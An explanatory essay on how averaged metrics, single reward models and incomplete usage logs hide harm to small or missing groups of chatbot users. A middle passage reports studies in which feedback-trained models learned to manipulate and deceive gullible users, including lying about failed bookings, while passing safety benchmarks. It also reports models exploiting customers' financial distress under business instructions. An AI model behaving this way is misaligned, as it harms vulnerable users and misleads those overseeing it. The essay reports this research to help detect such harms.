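The 16 comes from requiring the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 1.96 for statistical significance plus 0.84 for 80% power. The squared standard error of a difference between two averages is 2 × variance / n, so the multiplier is 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

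With a standard deviation of 1 and an effect of 0.05, each arm needs 6,400 members of the group. If the group makes up 2% of users, each arm needs 320,000 users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a group that small, each arm needs about 9.1 million users.

The loss of 2.0 points in the opening example is much easier to find. The rule requires only four members of the group per arm, which means 200 users per arm. The rule is rough for such small numbers, but a few dozen members would certainly be enough. The average in that example hid a severe harm only because nobody looked at the group separately. A company can miss a mild harm to a small group even when it does look at the group separately.

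A very large company can often run a big enough test. Two arms of 9.1 million users each would include about 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If a start-up split its 100,000 users into two equal arms, a group making up 2% of users would have only 1,000 members in each, and the test would reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 or more in that group.

These numbers apply only if the company knows who belongs to the group. If it uses a classifier and half the people flagged are outside the group and unaffected by the new version, the measured effect halves and the test needs four times as many flagged people. The company should also flag people using conversations from before the test, because a new version may change what people write and therefore whom the classifier flags.

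Some tests gradually move users to whichever version is doing better. Fewer people then get the worse version, but *Beyond ATE* points out that this leaves less data for learning how each version affects different people.

### More groups, more false alarms

Checking many groups creates another problem. If a new version has no effect on anyone and the company tests k separate groups at the 5% level, then

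chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^k

Suppose a new version harms no group, but each group's test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing harm. The chance that at least one group appears harmed is then 64% for 20 groups and over 99% for 100. An analyst who divides users by language, age, country and device can easily reach 100 groups, and will probably find one that the new version seems to have harmed.

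The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each result must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which raises the 16 in the rule to about 30. Each arm would need about 12,000 members of a group instead of 6,400, so protecting against false alarms makes real harm harder to detect. A company can limit this increase by naming a few groups before the test, perhaps those that could be harmed most, and checking anything it finds in other groups with a new experiment.

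### One reward model for conflicting preferences

Averaging also happens in training, when a company fits one reward model to everyone's ratings. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when ratings depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income.

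In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American government aid for low-income students. Suppose these customers are 80% of the total, and each loses 0.1 points of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grants. The other 20% gain 2.0 points each, because they learn how they can afford college. Mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 0.32 points. But 80% of customers prefer the reply that leaves them out, so a Bradley–Terry model scores that reply about 1.4 points higher, and training makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grants.

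Here, using average welfare would have protected the minority. Side-by-side choices did not, because they don't measure how much each person cares. If each person in the harmed 2% of the opening example lost 10 points instead of 2, average welfare would fall, but users would still prefer the new version by 98 to 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with many possible replies, the usual method ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count:

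Borda count of a reply = average probability that people prefer it to another reply

This ranking agrees with average welfare if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. No method can always recover average welfare from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Giving less weight to strong preferences can be good, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

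One proposed kind of reward model gives each reply a range of scores, which widens when people disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. Researchers tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness judgments and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness judgments, but only 53% when it was trained on both without labels showing which was which. Such a model can reveal a conflict that nobody recorded, but it doesn't identify who is on each side or determine whose preference should count.

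Nie and colleagues found a similar problem at Meta. The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied greatly between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so a reward model could predict feedback from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. This was one of several reasons they stopped using such models as a direct reward.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how accurately a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They had GPT-4 play two groups of people with different preferences, varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data, and checked how often the reward model picked the reply that a member of each group preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column, calculated from their results, is the average accuracy across both groups, weighted by their shares of the training data.

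| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority (%) | Accuracy for minority (%) | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model is less accurate than guessing for the minority, yet its average accuracy is as high as when the groups were the same size. A company that tested it on a typical sample of users would not detect the problem.

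The people a model serves badly need not share a social trait. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) used 1,300 emotional support conversations in which the person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5. They defined the majority as people who gave a 4 or 5 more than 60% of the time. The minority was everyone else, who accounted for 18.6% of conversations. That group could include people who were hard to please, were in deeper trouble or got poor support.

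Fu and colleagues trained one model to predict satisfaction, then split it into two and used an algorithm to assign each person to the one that fit their conversations better. F1 for low ratings from the minority rose from 0.29 to 0.80 in their best version, but F1 for low ratings from the majority fell from 0.21 to 0.08. The separate models were therefore better at identifying unhappy people in the minority, but could barely identify people in the majority who were usually satisfied and had a bad experience.

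### Harm aimed at a few

A model that can't tell what kind of person the user is has to give everyone the reply that suits the majority. If the conversation reveals this, the model can learn to give each group whatever that group rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how harmful this can be.

Researchers trained Llama 3, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few were "gameable", meaning they would approve of a harmful reply. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while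 giving everyone else appropriate advice. The results were similar when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

The trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, the harm barely fell. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in a booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

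The experiment used simulated users, whose weaknesses the researchers had designed, and a model that is now old, so it doesn't show that any company's product behaved this way. But the gameable users were pleased with the replies, which is why such harm might not appear even in satisfaction scores for each group.

Later work found that the outcome depends on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on simulated user feedback, half of it from gameable users. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting, but more when acting as a general-purpose chatbot that gave advice or discussed politics. Larger models seemed to respond better to an explicit warning sign, such as being told to act as a therapist, but also to be better at noticing a subtle wish for validation and catering to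 it. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would do this. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models, which are far larger.

A company can also cause this kind of harm without any training on feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then gave each model a business's instruction to promote the other one. Twelve of the models used the customer's distress or lack of money as a selling point. In one case, a customer who had said money was extremely tight asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund every time until it was instructed to promote the voucher, when it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

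Under a plain instruction, the Gemini models promoted the business's option in at least 86% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1%. Satisfaction scores might again miss the harm. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers with a hidden goal made people far more likely to choose the worse option, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Results for each group

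The obvious remedy for averaging is to report results by subgroup, which Meta's researchers did not do for their engagement score. Subgroup reporting works best for groups that a company can identify, has enough data on, and can measure with something better than the group's own approval.

A report of "no significant harm" may only mean that the group was too small for the test to detect harm. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test, in which the company sets the largest loss it would tolerate, say 0.05 points, and releases the new version only if there is evidence that the group's loss is smaller. Suppose the estimated change for a group is −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.06. An ordinary test would find no significant harm, because the interval includes zero. The non-inferiority test would not clear the release, because a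 loss of 0.08, which is over the limit, is still plausible. A company that applied this rule to every small group might rarely release anything, so it would have to choose the groups and the tolerable loss carefully.

A group's result is also an average. As *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains, such results show differences between groups but not variation within them. A good result for users over 65 could hide a bad one for those with dementia. Machine learning can predict the effect on each person from many traits at once. But *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) warns that these predictions, averaged over a group, may not match the effect an experiment measured for that group. A company should compare the two before relying on the predictions.

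### Scoring the worst-off group

A company can judge each version by its score in the group where it does worst, instead of reading a long table of results. On this measure, a version that gave 98% of users a gain of 0.02 points and the other 2% a gain of 0.01 points would beat the version in the opening example, although its average gain is only about a third as large.

Chakraborty and colleagues applied this idea to training. Their method chooses the model that maximises

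minimum of (score in group 1, score in group 2, …)

with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It doesn't need to know the groups in advance. It starts with two reward models, assigns each person to the one that better predicts their choices, retrains both and repeats. After four rounds it had sorted all the simulated people correctly.

In one comparison, GPT-4 judged replies from the trained models against replies from the original model. With a single reward model and groups of equal size, the trained model's replies won 56.0% of the time by the first group's preferences and 52.0% by the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. With the worst-group method, they were 57.5% and 60.0%, so the trained model's replies won more than half the time for both groups. The people were simulated and had two clear sets of preferences,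 and real users are unlikely to divide so neatly.

It is also hard to tell which group is worst off. Side-by-side choices determine only the differences between scores within a group, so they can't show whether that group is worse off than another. Ratings have the same problem because reporting functions differ between groups, so the same rating can reflect different levels of welfare.

Chance can also make a group appear harmed. Suppose a company checks 20 groups, each with 200 members per arm, and the new version affects nobody. With a standard deviation of 1, the worst group will still appear to lose about 0.19 points on average. A strict worst-group rule would also reject a large gain for everyone else to avoid a tiny loss for one group, which few people would want in every case.

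### LinkedIn's inequality index

LinkedIn looked for a measure that would reveal uneven effects without a list of groups. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how the company added the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare income inequality, to its A/B tests. If x is each user's value on some metric, such as their number of visits, then

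A = 1 − [average of x^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε)) / (average of x)

where ε is any positive number other than 1. The index is 0 when everyone has the same value, and rises with inequality. A higher ε expresses a stronger dislike of inequality.

Suppose ten people each visit a site once a day, and either of two new features would double the total to 20 visits. With the first, everyone visits twice, while with the second, five people visit four times and five stop coming. Let ε be 0.5, so that the formula uses square roots.

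- First feature: the average square root is √2, its square is 2, and A = 1 − 2/2 = 0.
- Second feature: the average square root is (5 × 2 + 5 × 0)/10 = 1, its square is 1, and A = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

Multiplying the average by 1 − A gives the number of visits per person that the decision maker would consider just as good if everyone visited equally often. For the second feature this is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the site's starting level. An ordinary A/B test would show both features doubling the average.

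To choose ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues ask decision makers how much they would give up for equality. For example, suppose half of a site's users account for 95% of its million weekly sessions, and a change would reduce that share to 70%. The decision makers give the lowest number of weekly sessions they would accept in exchange. Someone who answers about 750,000 has an ε of 0.5. LinkedIn can then treat a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing about 1% of sessions.

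LinkedIn applied the index to thousands of experiments and reviewed the most extreme results every month with the teams responsible. Changes that were neutral on average often helped or hurt some members. One attempt to promote a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Improvements in speed and reliability often helped the least active members most, perhaps because they had slower phones and connections. Teams usually hadn't intended these effects and learned of them from the index.

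The index can still miss a small group. Suppose everyone starts with a welfare of 5, and the new version moves 98% of people to 5.1 and 2% to 3, as in the opening example. With ε at 0.5, A is only 0.001, and the release looks good. The index would be large enough to stop the release only if ε were above about 3.2. Someone with that ε would give up more than 80% of the million sessions to reduce the 95% share to 70%.

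The index also ignores which users have which values. If half of users make one visit and half make three, and a new version of the system reverses the two groups' counts, the average and the index stay the same even though half the users have lost two visits each. The index also shares any faults of the metric it is computed from. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found notifications a powerful way to reduce inequality in engagement because they bring the least active members back, but an index of engagement doesn't show whether those members are better off for coming back.

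## Who never enters the data?

LinkedIn's index covered members who barely used the site, but only because LinkedIn had a record of their visits. Some people leave no record, and researchers exclude others before calculating a metric. Chatterji and colleagues left six groups out of the ChatGPT conversations they used to calculate the ratio of Good to Bad interactions.

| Left out | Whose experience this may remove |
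|---|---|
| Users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages | People with confidential work or private troubles |
| Users who gave an age under 18 | Minors who told the truth about their age |
| Conversations that users had deleted | People who found a conversation useless or embarrassing, or feared that someone at home would read it |
| Deactivated and banned accounts | People who gave up on ChatGPT, people who broke its rules, and anyone OpenAI banned by mistake |
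| Logged-out users | Newcomers and occasional users |
| Business, Enterprise and Education plans | People who use ChatGPT through an employer or a university |

The second column is partly guesswork, because the study doesn't compare the people it excluded with those it kept. In their list of exclusions, Chatterji and colleagues explain only the one for logged-out users. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, but the researchers had logged-out messages only from March 2025 onward, so they dropped them all for consistency. Privacy is a plausible reason for several of the other exclusions, because the researchers designed the study so that none of them read any messages.

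Leaving out closed accounts can change the results for past months. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in May and 80 are satisfied. Over the summer, 10 of the other 20 close their accounts. A researcher who samples May's conversations in September and skips closed accounts will find that 80 of 90 people were satisfied, or 89% instead of 80%.

Small groups can also be left out of the results. In a separate analysis of users' occupations, the company that held the employment data released results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthetists, the researchers would have seen them only within a broader category, such as medical professionals, or not at all.

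### People who don't rate

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users rate it, and 90% of those are pleased. If nobody else is pleased, the share of all users who are pleased is 0.9%. If everybody else is, the share is 99.9%. In general, where r is the share of users who rate and p is the share of raters who are pleased,

lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The range is 1 − r wide, which here is 99 percentage points. Its width doesn't depend on the number of ratings, so ten million ratings from 1% of users leave it as wide as ten thousand would. To narrow it, a company needs ratings from a larger share of its users or an assumption about those who gave none.

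The usual assumption is that silent users are like the raters. This fails if pleased and displeased people rate at different rates, in which case

true odds = odds among raters × (response rate of displeased users / response rate of pleased users)

where the odds are the number of pleased people for each displeased person. Among the raters in the example, the odds are 9 to 1. If pleased users are nine times as likely to leave a rating, the true odds are 1 to 1, and only half of all users are pleased. If displeased users are three times as likely to leave one, the true odds are 27 to 1, and 96% are pleased.

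Response rates vary widely between products. Users of Meta's chatbot add a heart to about one message in a thousand. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) reports a far higher rate for Mental, an app marketed mainly to men. After each chatbot session, users could rate it from one to five stars. They rated 34,748 of 59,602 sessions (58.3%), with an average of 4.5 stars.

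Even with that response rate, the average across all sessions could be anywhere from 3.0, if every unrated session deserved one star, to 4.7, if every one deserved five. Neither extreme is likely, but McAlister and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to rate their sessions.

The range also covers only the people in the study. Of the 24,792 people who used Mental during the period, the researchers excluded 9,133 who lived outside the United States, 10,224 others who had no paid subscription, and 353 who had no valid session with the chatbot. That left 5,082, about a fifth of the total. Some of those who never subscribed had presumably tried the app and decided it wasn't worth paying for.

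Researchers can check whether people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of another mental health chatbot, includes this comparison, using demographic and clinical characteristics. It can detect, for example, a difference in how depressed people were at the start, but not whether non-respondents liked the chatbot less, because the survey has no answers from them.

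### People who leave

If 80 users rate a product 4.5 and 20 rate it 2, the average is 4.0. When the 20 leave, the average rises to 4.5, although nobody is better off. A company that followed the original 100 people would notice that it had lost a fifth of them, but one that looked only at its total number of users might not, because new people may have joined.

Some retention figures also give little weight to people who leave early. At Mental, users followed 92.6% of sessions with another one, yet 30.6% of users had only one session. Someone with 50 sessions adds 49 returns to the 92.6% figure, while someone who quits after one session adds only one failure to return.

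Departures can also raise engagement per person. Suppose 100 people sign up in the same month. Half send 10 messages a day and half send 2, so the average is 6. If 30 of the lighter users stop, the average among those still active rises to 7.7, although nobody is writing more than before. Chatterji and colleagues report that daily messages per weekly active user have grown among ChatGPT users regardless of when they joined. Departures can't fully explain this growth, because total messages from the earliest users also reached a record high.

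Studies of welfare have the same difficulty. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They asked users about their lives, which most product metrics don't cover. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale of 0 to 10, and users also reported sleeping better, having better relationships and leaving home on more days.

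But the study included only people who answered a questionnaire inside the app at the start and again in week four, so it very likely missed anyone who had stopped using Ash by then. The researchers compared each person with their own earlier answers, so the unhappiest people could not have raised the result just by leaving, as they could in the example with 80 and 20 users. The result could still have risen if people whose lives were getting worse dropped out. If as many people dropped out as stayed, an average fall of 0.5 points among the dropouts would cancel the whole gain.

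Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours people who remained engaged, and that others may have left because they felt very bad or well enough to stop. They also drew a random sample of 1,000 registered users to show typical use. The median person in that sample used Ash on 11 of the first 28 days, compared with 19 in the main study. But even this sample included only people who were active in the fourth week, so typical use among everyone who signed up was probably lower.

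The study had no control group either, so people who felt bad when they signed up might have improved without Ash. The researchers added questions about age and gender late, so they have answers from only 91 participants, about three quarters of them women. Nobody can tell from the results whether Ash helped older people or men as much as others.

### How departures can make a product worse

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described a further problem, which arises when a company retrains a model on data from its current users. A group that the model serves badly will tend to leave. The next version then learns from fewer of its members, serves those who remain even worse, and drives more of them away. In their model, the size of each group changes from one round to the next by

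users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

where the share who stay falls as the model makes more errors for that group.

An invented example shows how this can look like progress. Each month, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, join a service, and each group loses a share of its users equal to the model's error rate for that group. A group stops growing when as many people leave as join, so its eventual size is 1,000 divided by its error rate. The company then retrains the model on its current users, most of whom belong to group A.

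| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Users in A | Users in B | Average error rate over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 10% | 40% | 10,000 | 2,500 | 16.0% |
| Retrained version, after numbers settle | 8% | 50% | 12,500 | 2,000 | 13.8% |

The company gains users and its average error rate falls, while the service gets worse for everyone in group B. Half of the people who join are in group B, but by the end the group makes up only 14% of users.

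Disparities can develop even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two equally sized groups for which the model was about equally accurate. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The researchers also tested the idea on an autocomplete keyboard. They trained versions of it on different mixes of tweets in Standard American English and African American English, and paid 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets in one of the two dialects. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the keyboard. The researchers fed these answers into the model to simulate how each group would grow or shrink. The test shows only that the spiral is plausible, because the researchers did not observe anyone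 leaving and the workers were copying other people's tweets.

Such a spiral would run faster the more readily people leave. At Mental, each extra star went with 35% higher odds that the user would come back, but about 88% returned even after giving a session one star. These were paying subscribers, many of them in distress, and they may have had few other places to go. A group with no good alternative may put up with poor service, and its low ratings then remain in the data. People may also leave for reasons other than errors, and *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the model to people who leave because of how a system treats different members of their own group.

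For a chatbot, the effect is probably weaker than for a keyboard that learns only from its users, because a language model gets most of its knowledge from other text. The effect matters more where a company uses ratings as a reward signal, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update, because speakers of a dialect who leave also stop giving thumbs-down ratings.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a training method that ignores small errors and gives extra weight to large ones, so it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In the autocomplete simulation, it raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the majority. However, the method may mistake faulty or malicious data for a minority that needs help. It also needs some examples from a group to learn from, and the researchers note that no algorithm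 can protect a group that has almost vanished from the data.

### Minors who say they are adults

When researchers exclude users who give an age under 18, they remove the minors who told the truth but keep, for example, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19. In a survey of Americans aged 9 to 17 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 67% had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of all respondents mentioned ChatGPT. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, so a 10-year-old can't open an account without giving a false age.

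OpenAI now estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, instead of relying only on the age people give. The system, announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), uses signs such as the topics a person discusses and the times of day they are active. Accounts it classes as underage now get ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections that OpenAI launched in August 2026.

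The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) describes a test of this system. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young teenagers about locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

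According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responded that the system deliberately combines several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protection. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have moved, but it does show that a child can be counted as an adult in the data for at least a week, even after saying they are a child.

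OpenAI's system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so the error would have affected roughly 12 million. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The error rate may have fallen since.

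If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, those 12 million minors make up only 1.3% of the people recorded as adults, so they barely affect an average for adults. Misclassifying adults as teenagers has a much larger effect on the results for teenagers. Adults have complained that the system put them in teen mode, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. If it did this to 2% of 900 million adults, those 18 million people would make up 17% of everyone recorded as a teenager. The teenage data would also lack the 12 million minors who passed as adults, and those who lie about their age to avoid restrictions may be most in need of protection.

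A company may still use minors' reactions in its decisions when it leaves them out of a published study. The Institute's testers, posing as teenagers, received requests for feedback in the middle of simulated crises. After one tester described going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked which of two replies they preferred. Another got a request to rate the app an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. If a real teenager had answered, the company would have collected a satisfaction rating from someone seriously ill.

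Outsiders who want to know how teenagers fare have to use actors and scripts. The Institute sent the same prompts before and after the launch of the teen version. Psychiatrists thought 201 of them called for a crisis resource, and the share of these that got a reply naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed hotline information appearing more often for under-18s in that period. Both findings could be right, since scripted prompts differ from what teenagers write, but only OpenAI can see its data.

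### People who never become users

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, equivalent to nearly 10% of the world's adults. Many of the other 90% didn't want to use it. Others lacked or couldn't afford a suitable device or connection, or spoke a language in which the chatbot was of little use. Usage logs can't distinguish these groups because they include none of them. People who try to use a system but can't get it to start may also be missing from the logs, like the deaf participants who couldn't wake Amazon's Alexa.

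An average over current users can even discourage a company from reaching these people. Suppose a chatbot gives each of 100 million users 1.0 points of benefit. The company then adds a language, and 20 million new people gain 0.6 points each, because the model is weaker in that language. Total benefit rises from 100 million points to 112 million, and nobody is worse off, but the average benefit falls from 1.0 to 0.93. This is the reverse of what happened when the 20 unhappy users left.

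Satisfaction scores would probably fall in the same way, so a manager whose bonus depended on the average would benefit from leaving the language out.

### People on the other side of the conversation

A chatbot can also affect people who have never opened it. For example, two sisters might disagree about who should look after their father. Each describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which tells her she is being reasonable and drafts a firm message to the other. Both give it a thumbs-up. The company records two satisfied users and two completed tasks. It doesn't record that the quarrel got worse, or that the father, who has no account, is still waiting for someone to take him to the doctor.

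Experiments on personal advice similarly leave out the people whom the user's choices affect. When people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, they became less willing to make amends, but the researchers didn't hear from the other person in the conflict. In the Ash study, users' average satisfaction with their personal relationships rose from 4.50 to 5.03 on a scale of 1 to 9. Only the users answered that question, and their partners and friends may have agreed that the relationships improved or may have found the users harder to live with.

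Effects on other people can also be good. A man who sleeps better may be kinder to his children, and a clear explanation of a diagnosis can help a whole family. But not every loss to a third party is a reason to change the product. If a chatbot helps a tenant recover a deposit that the landlord had no right to keep, the landlord is worse off but has no grounds for complaint. A company that surveyed everyone its chatbot affected would still have to decide whose dissatisfaction should count.

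Parents are among the few non-users OpenAI gives a formal role. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in danger. The Institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour each, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts begin only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but the Institute says some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Even a working alert only informs the parent about the conversation and doesn't collect the parent's view of how the child is doing.

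### When it is right to leave people out

Some of these gaps exist because people chose them or because filling them would do harm. Someone who deletes a conversation may be hiding it from a violent partner. If a company contacted the other person in a user's quarrel to ask how it ended, it would reveal what the user had said in confidence. The rule that hid groups of fewer than 100 users makes it harder to identify users by their occupation.

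Collecting more accurate information about users can also reduce their privacy. Adults whom ChatGPT wrongly classes as teenagers can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Some of the adults in TechRadar's report found this intrusive. A company that demanded proof of age from everyone would have more accurate data on teenagers, but it would also collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of adults. It might also turn away people who have no such documents.

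Even when people are left out for a good reason, the remaining data may not represent them. If 10% of users opt out and 80% of the rest are pleased, then between 72% and 82% of all users are pleased, depending on how many of those who opted out are. That range is narrow enough for many decisions, but the data can't show whether any of the people who opted out are pleased.

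## Which measures would register the people now missed?

A company needs evidence from outside its usage logs to learn about people who left, opted out or never rated anything, and about people whose logs look good while their lives get worse.

### Taking the product away

A product's benefit is the difference between users' lives with it and without it, so the most direct way to measure the benefit is to take the product away from a random group of users. Economists did this first with social media. Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Those who deactivated it spent more time with friends and family, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Larger trials before the 2020 election compared six weeks away with one week away. The longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for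 Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to chatbots. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for 14 days in the treatment group and one day in the control group. The control group's one-day block was meant to give both groups similar expectations and reasons to drop out.

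People who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Their working hours, mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. By then, the group that had abstained for longer also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which had not been apparent at the end of the two weeks without AI.

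Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. In 7.7% of their written answers, people in the two-week group described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. If they had asked ChatGPT instead, each question might have counted as a completed task and received a thumbs-up, but no engagement, satisfaction or task-completion metric would have recorded that they missed a conversation with a colleague.

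The evidence for the fall in loneliness is moderate (p = 0.028), and participants knew which group they were in. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. That probably removed both people who benefit greatly from AI and people who depend on it too much to stop.

Trials like this are affordable for a large company. The estimated effect was about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and 80% power requires 2.8, so a trial with a good chance of detecting the same effect would need

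625 × (2.8 / 2.2)² ≈ 1,000 people

Paying half of a 1,000-person sample $40 a week to abstain from using the system for two weeks would cost about $40,000. Recruitment is harder for small groups. To find 1,000 people from a group that makes up 2% of users, researchers would have to screen 50,000 users.

Researchers can also ask people to use a chatbot more. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), a random group of French adults agreed to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that the first group rated the conversations as enjoyable. A satisfaction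 metric would therefore have wrongly suggested that the conversations were good for them. But these people talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and people who seek one out may gain more.

The choice of comparison also matters. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 students. Daily chats with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal entry, while texting a fellow student did reduce it.

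A company could run a cheaper version by withholding one feature, such as memory or voice, from a random 1% of users for six months and surveying everyone by email, including those who leave. This would include people who would refuse to give up the whole product, but it would measure only the effect of that feature.

However a study is designed, it helps users only if someone acts on the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

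### Asking people what went wrong

A survey can ask about specific events instead of overall satisfaction. Instagram ran a survey like this in 2021, and court documents make it possible to compare the answers with prevalence, the company's preferred measure. Prevalence is the share of views that go to content that breaks Instagram's rules.

Meta, which owns Instagram, estimated that between 0.05% and 0.06% of views were of content violating its standards on bullying and harassment. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta compares this estimate with the company's internal survey from roughly the same time, which asked users about the previous seven days.

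| Experience in the past seven days | All users (%) | Ages 13–15 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw bullying | 28.3 | 27.2 |
| Was the target of bullying | 8.1 | 10.8 |
| Received unwanted advances | 11.9 | 13.0 |

Both measures could be accurate. If a share p of views breaks the rules, and such views are spread evenly, a person who sees n posts has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)^n

of seeing at least one. With p at 0.055%, someone who sees 600 posts in a week has a 28% chance. The complaint gives another reason for the gap, which is that most of the bullying on Instagram doesn't violate Meta's rules. Prevalence also can't show who was the target, since a cruel comment counts as one view whether a stranger or the victim reads it.

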